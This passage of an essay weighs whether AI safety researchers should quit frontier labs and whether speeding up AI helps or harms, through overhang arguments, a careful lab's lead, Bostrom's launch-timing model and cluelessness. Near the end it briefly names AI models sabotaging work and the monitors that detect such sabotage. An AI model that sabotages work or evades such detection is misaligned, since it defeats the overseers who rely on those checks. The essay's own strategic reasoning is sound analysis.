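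Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon's warning was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

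This is George's dilemma again. The students who took €10 in the experiments did nothing for the mice, while the people Coxon described were trying to make AI safer. They also had to consider that a replacement might do the job worse, whereas it made little difference which student took the €10. Still, the experiments suggest that people who feel replaceable will accept things they would refuse if the decision were theirs alone, even if they haven't changed their minds about what is right.

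In October, Bengio addressed an appeal to people in this position. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff at the leading companies have far more information and resources to bring about change than the public does. He said he wasn't passing judgement on them, and asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that may be "pushing humanity towards the brink". But he rejected the arguments that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and that each company must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. In his view, neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build it safely.

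He also warned about motivated reasoning, which he blamed for his own years of playing down the risks. Falk and Szech had the same worry about their charity experiment, where people might call themselves replaceable to justify keeping the money. They therefore asked 87 people with nothing at stake to predict how the groups would behave, and the answers were very similar to the participants' own. An AI researcher could similarly ask people outside the company how soon somebody else would do the same work, and how well.

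One resignation may achieve little if the company can fill the post within weeks. If many safety researchers left together, the company would struggle to replace them, because the people best qualified to take over would be leaving too. Those who left could also do useful work elsewhere. Bengio wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and Benton was about to join the evaluators at METR.

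I think the strongest reason to stay is that the people most worried about AI are the most likely to answer an appeal to leave. Those who remained would on average be more optimistic about the risks, and they would decide when the next model was safe enough to release. That would make the unilateralist's curse worse, unless the people who left could persuade governments or the public to restrain the companies. Coxon's warning reached a vast audience, but that alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

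## When a speedup helps, and when its direction is unknown

If advanced AI arriving a week earlier can cause a disaster, it can also prevent one. People who urge AI researchers to slow down usually assume that an earlier arrival is worse.

In the example of the safeguard with an unknown date, bringing the dangerous capability forward by a week has a 1 in 104 chance of causing the disaster, and bringing the safeguard forward by a week has the same chance of preventing it. Much AI research does some of both. If a method brings the capability forward by one week and the safeguard by two, the safeguard gains a week on the capability, and the method saves about 9,600 lives in expectation. Small shifts in time therefore matter when the threshold is uncertain, but they can help as well as harm.

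Some defenders of speedups argue that certain kinds make the world safer, or at least better for people alive today.

### Overhangs

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI systems for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Similarly, he thought that if safety researchers slowed the growth of spending on training runs, companies would later scale up faster from a lower starting point. He would rather see transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, presumably because a company that has spent only $1 billion can still raise its spending tenfold in one step. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, that step equals about 20 months of growth.

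Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability, since people discover that a model can do something new by getting it to do it. Developers also have no theory for determining which capabilities are safe in which model. A trick that is harmless in GPT-3 may be dangerous in GPT-4, so Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die that is loaded slightly more against us each time.

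Conjecture is right that removing an overhang raises capability now. Christiano's argument is about what happens later, which depends on how the field behaves after a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) describes two simple possibilities. Labs might catch up to where they would have been, or they might continue at the old rate from where they stopped. Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year and becomes dangerous at 60, but a slowdown stops it from rising for the first year.

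| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 | Reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10 | 20 | 30 | End of year 6 |
| Slowdown, then the old rate | 0 | 10 | 20 | End of year 7 |
| Slowdown, then catching up | 0 | 20 | 30 | End of year 6 |

If labs go back to the old rate, the danger comes a year later and progress is never faster than before. If they catch up, the danger comes on the original date, and labs make two years of progress in the second year. Safety researchers lose no time overall, but they get more time with worse models and less with better ones. This does the most harm when it comes late. If labs stop at 50 for the whole sixth year and then catch up at once, they reach 60 on the old date without having studied anything in between.

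The effect of a speedup depends on how the field would have progressed without it. If labs would have caught up anyway, the pass-through is 0, so the speedup makes progress smoother without bringing the danger closer. If they would have gone back to the old rate, the pass-through is 1, so the speedup brings the danger forward by the full time saved and doesn't make progress smoother. AI Impacts expects the pass-through to be somewhere between 0 and 1.

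Labs can catch up only if chips, algorithms and funding keep improving during the slowdown and the labs can use all of the improvement at once. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, labs can catch up by spending more. But labs learn from each training run, so a huge run should go better if they did one a tenth as large the year before. Slower progress also brings in less revenue and fewer recruits, so labs have fewer resources for catching up.

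RLHF fits the catching-up path fairly well in one respect, because a lab can apply it to an existing model. If everyone had ignored it for two more years, models would have kept growing and then become much more useful all at once. The investment that useful models attract would not have caught up as quickly, because a company can't build two years' worth of data centres in a month.

Christiano thought overhang effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF. That alone would still leave a slowdown slightly better, so his justification for the work depended on RLHF's value to later safety research. The overhang argument is also hard to combine with the replaceability defence. If someone else would have developed RLHF ten weeks later, the overhang could have lasted only ten weeks, so the short delay that makes the harm small also makes the avoided overhang small.

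There is little historical evidence for rapid catching up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress, and the closest case it found was the land speed record. War interrupted racing while engines kept improving. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a car first used a jet engine to set a record. Progress was very fast for the next two years, but the record never quite returned to its old trend. A comment on the article's LessWrong version adds a possible case, the tonnage of the American navy between the world wars, though most other great powers' navies showed no such jump.

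Examples are probably scarce partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and talented people leave a field while a ban lasts. The scarcity is therefore better evidence about pauses than about RLHF, since labs can adopt a method they had overlooked without anyone repealing a ban.

Opinions differ on how much a jump would matter. *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps, because they leave developers so little time to evaluate a system and correct it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* answers that delay is the direct effect of slowing down and the rebound only a side effect. The slowdown does harm overall only if the rebound is so fast that researchers know less about safety at each level of capability than they would have without the slowdown, which is possible but needs evidence. *Isn’t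 it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects the most ambitious version of the overhang argument, which is to advance AI as fast as possible so that the smartest systems always need most of the world's hardware. It calls this suicidal while alignment is so far from solved.

### A careful company in the lead

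Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can make the whole industry safer, and that such a company has more influence when it is ahead. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods for others to adopt, and its practices attract recruits. When someone joins because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people do, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

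In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He also emphasizes a second concession, that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

This means that only the *extra* influence counts in favour of leading. Let I₁ be the number of percentage points by which a company's influence lowers the risk of disaster when it leads, and I₂ the number when it is a close second. If its leading brings the critical date forward by a months, and each month adds k points of risk, then leading makes the world safer only if

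I₁ − I₂ > k × a.

Suppose the company would lower the risk by three percentage points if it came first and by two if it came second. When safety methods and the capability are expected on the same date, each month of acceleration adds 1.1 points of risk. Speeding up to come first would then reduce the risk overall only if the acceleration were less than four weeks.

Nobody has measured this influence. Amodei is describing his own recruiting experience, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. Amodei also points out that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the industry. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that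 the recommendation depended on Anthropic being in the lead.

A careful lab might also handle the first dangerous system better than its rival would. In the example of two labs expected to arrive together, speeding up the careful lab by a week raises its chance of being first by 3.1 percentage points. The first arrival comes only about half a week sooner, because the other lab gets there first half the time anyway, and the earlier arrival adds about 0.13 points of risk. The speedup is therefore worthwhile if disaster is at least four points less likely when the careful lab arrives first.

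Rivals' reactions raise that figure. If each lab makes up half of what the other gains, the careful lab extends its lead by only two-thirds of a week, and the first arrival comes a week sooner. The careful lab would then have to be about 12 points safer.

A lead can make an AI developer safer only if the developer spends it on safety, as the leader does in Armstrong's race model. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause in this way, because the pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. If an engineer's work gains the developer a week and the developer uses it to win customers, the engineer has sped up the field and done little for safety.

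### Bostrom's case against waiting too long

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that served human interests might be able to cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how much risk would be worth taking for that benefit. He thinks building superintelligence is more like dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

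He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 per cent.

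This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, it may be better to wait, although some people will die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

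or immediately if this is below zero. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is a little over nine years. Either way, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, since from then on another year's deaths cost more than another year of research gains. If safety research halves the risk every year, it pays to wait until the risk is down to about 3 per cent. Bostrom finds that very long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, but not so slowly that waiting is pointless.

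Bostrom's most direct argument for speeding up relies on the large safety gains he expects once researchers have the real system to study. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to skip the five years entirely, if that were possible, and then pause for about 16 months before launching.

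Even by this standard, many speedups would be harmful. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, Bostrom's figures imply that launching a month sooner is worth about 0.1 percentage points of extra risk. But in the two-date model, if safety methods and the capability are expected at the same time, a month's speedup adds 1.1 points, so it harms the people now alive on balance. If safety methods are expected six years before the capability, a month's speedup adds 0.15 points and is worth about 0.2, so it helps them slightly.

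The answer depends even more on whose lives are counted. Bostrom's calculation includes only existing people and leaves future generations to later work. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* did consider future generations. By its most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely. Lowering the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

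At that exchange rate, getting superintelligence a week sooner justifies an extra risk of about 1 in 50 billion. On the 2026 figures, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, it justifies about 1 in 2,700. The papers are consistent, because Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone concerned mainly with existing people would have to balance speed against safety. But at the earlier exchange rate, almost any speedup that adds any risk isn't worth it.

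Existing people also may not want the gamble that the calculation supports. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that they care about future generations as well as their own lifespans. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's simple comparison also doesn't account for how the years are distributed. He notes that x can stand for the fraction of people who die, so a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would pass the test if the other three gained their 1,400 years.

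Replaceability also reduces the benefits of a speedup. If an engineer's week of work brings superintelligence forward by ten hours, at most about 70,000 people who would otherwise have died live to see it. If someone else would have done the same work at the same time, the engineer saved none of them.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

These calculations cover only effects that somebody has thought of. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects are a tiny part of an act's consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even trivial acts change when people meet and which children they have, and the consequences continue for as long as there are people. Lenman doubted that we can assume the unknown good and bad effects balance out.

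Hilary Greaves argued in "Cluelessness" (2016) that we can sometimes set aside an act's unforeseeable effects when deciding what to do. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other. Even if these effects turn out to be enormous, they give us no reason to help or not to help. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought complex cluelessness was the harder problem. It arises when we have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, giving people bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad.

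If a lab releases a model a week early, different people will meet and different children will be born, and one of them may end up mattering more than the model. We have no evidence that the earlier date makes these outcomes better or worse, so these effects cancel in expectation. Lost safety research and greater public alarm don't cancel in the same way, because we have some evidence about each. Suppose a speedup adds between 0.5 and 1 point of risk by leaving less time for research, and removes between 0.2 and 1.5 points by making governments more careful. The net effect could then be anything from 0.8 points more risk to 1 point less, and we have no more reason to pick zero than any other number in that range.

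Philosophers disagree about what to do when the direction of an effect is unknown. Some say we should act on our best guess, while others think neither choice is better. Neither view does much to help a safety researcher excuse a speedup on the grounds that nobody can tell whether it does harm, because then nobody can tell whether the benefits of the research outweigh the harm either.

The most useful evidence of whether a speedup helps or harms is whether the work advances the protection or the danger more. A reliable way to detect sabotage by AI models brings a safeguard closer, and if it doesn't make the models more capable, getting it a week earlier probably helps. A cheaper way to train models brings the danger closer, so people who defend the work need evidence of a specific benefit that offsets this. If they argue that it reduces an overhang, they should be able to show that labs kept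 training larger models while overlooking the method, and could have adopted it within weeks. If they argue that it gives a careful company more influence, they should be able to show that rivals copied the company's precautions and didn't only try to match its release dates.

Even weak evidence about the direction can matter. Suppose that if a week decides the outcome in the safeguard example, it has a 55 per cent chance of making things worse and a 45 per cent chance of making them better. Most of the expected harm cancels, but about 960 of the 9,600 expected deaths remain.
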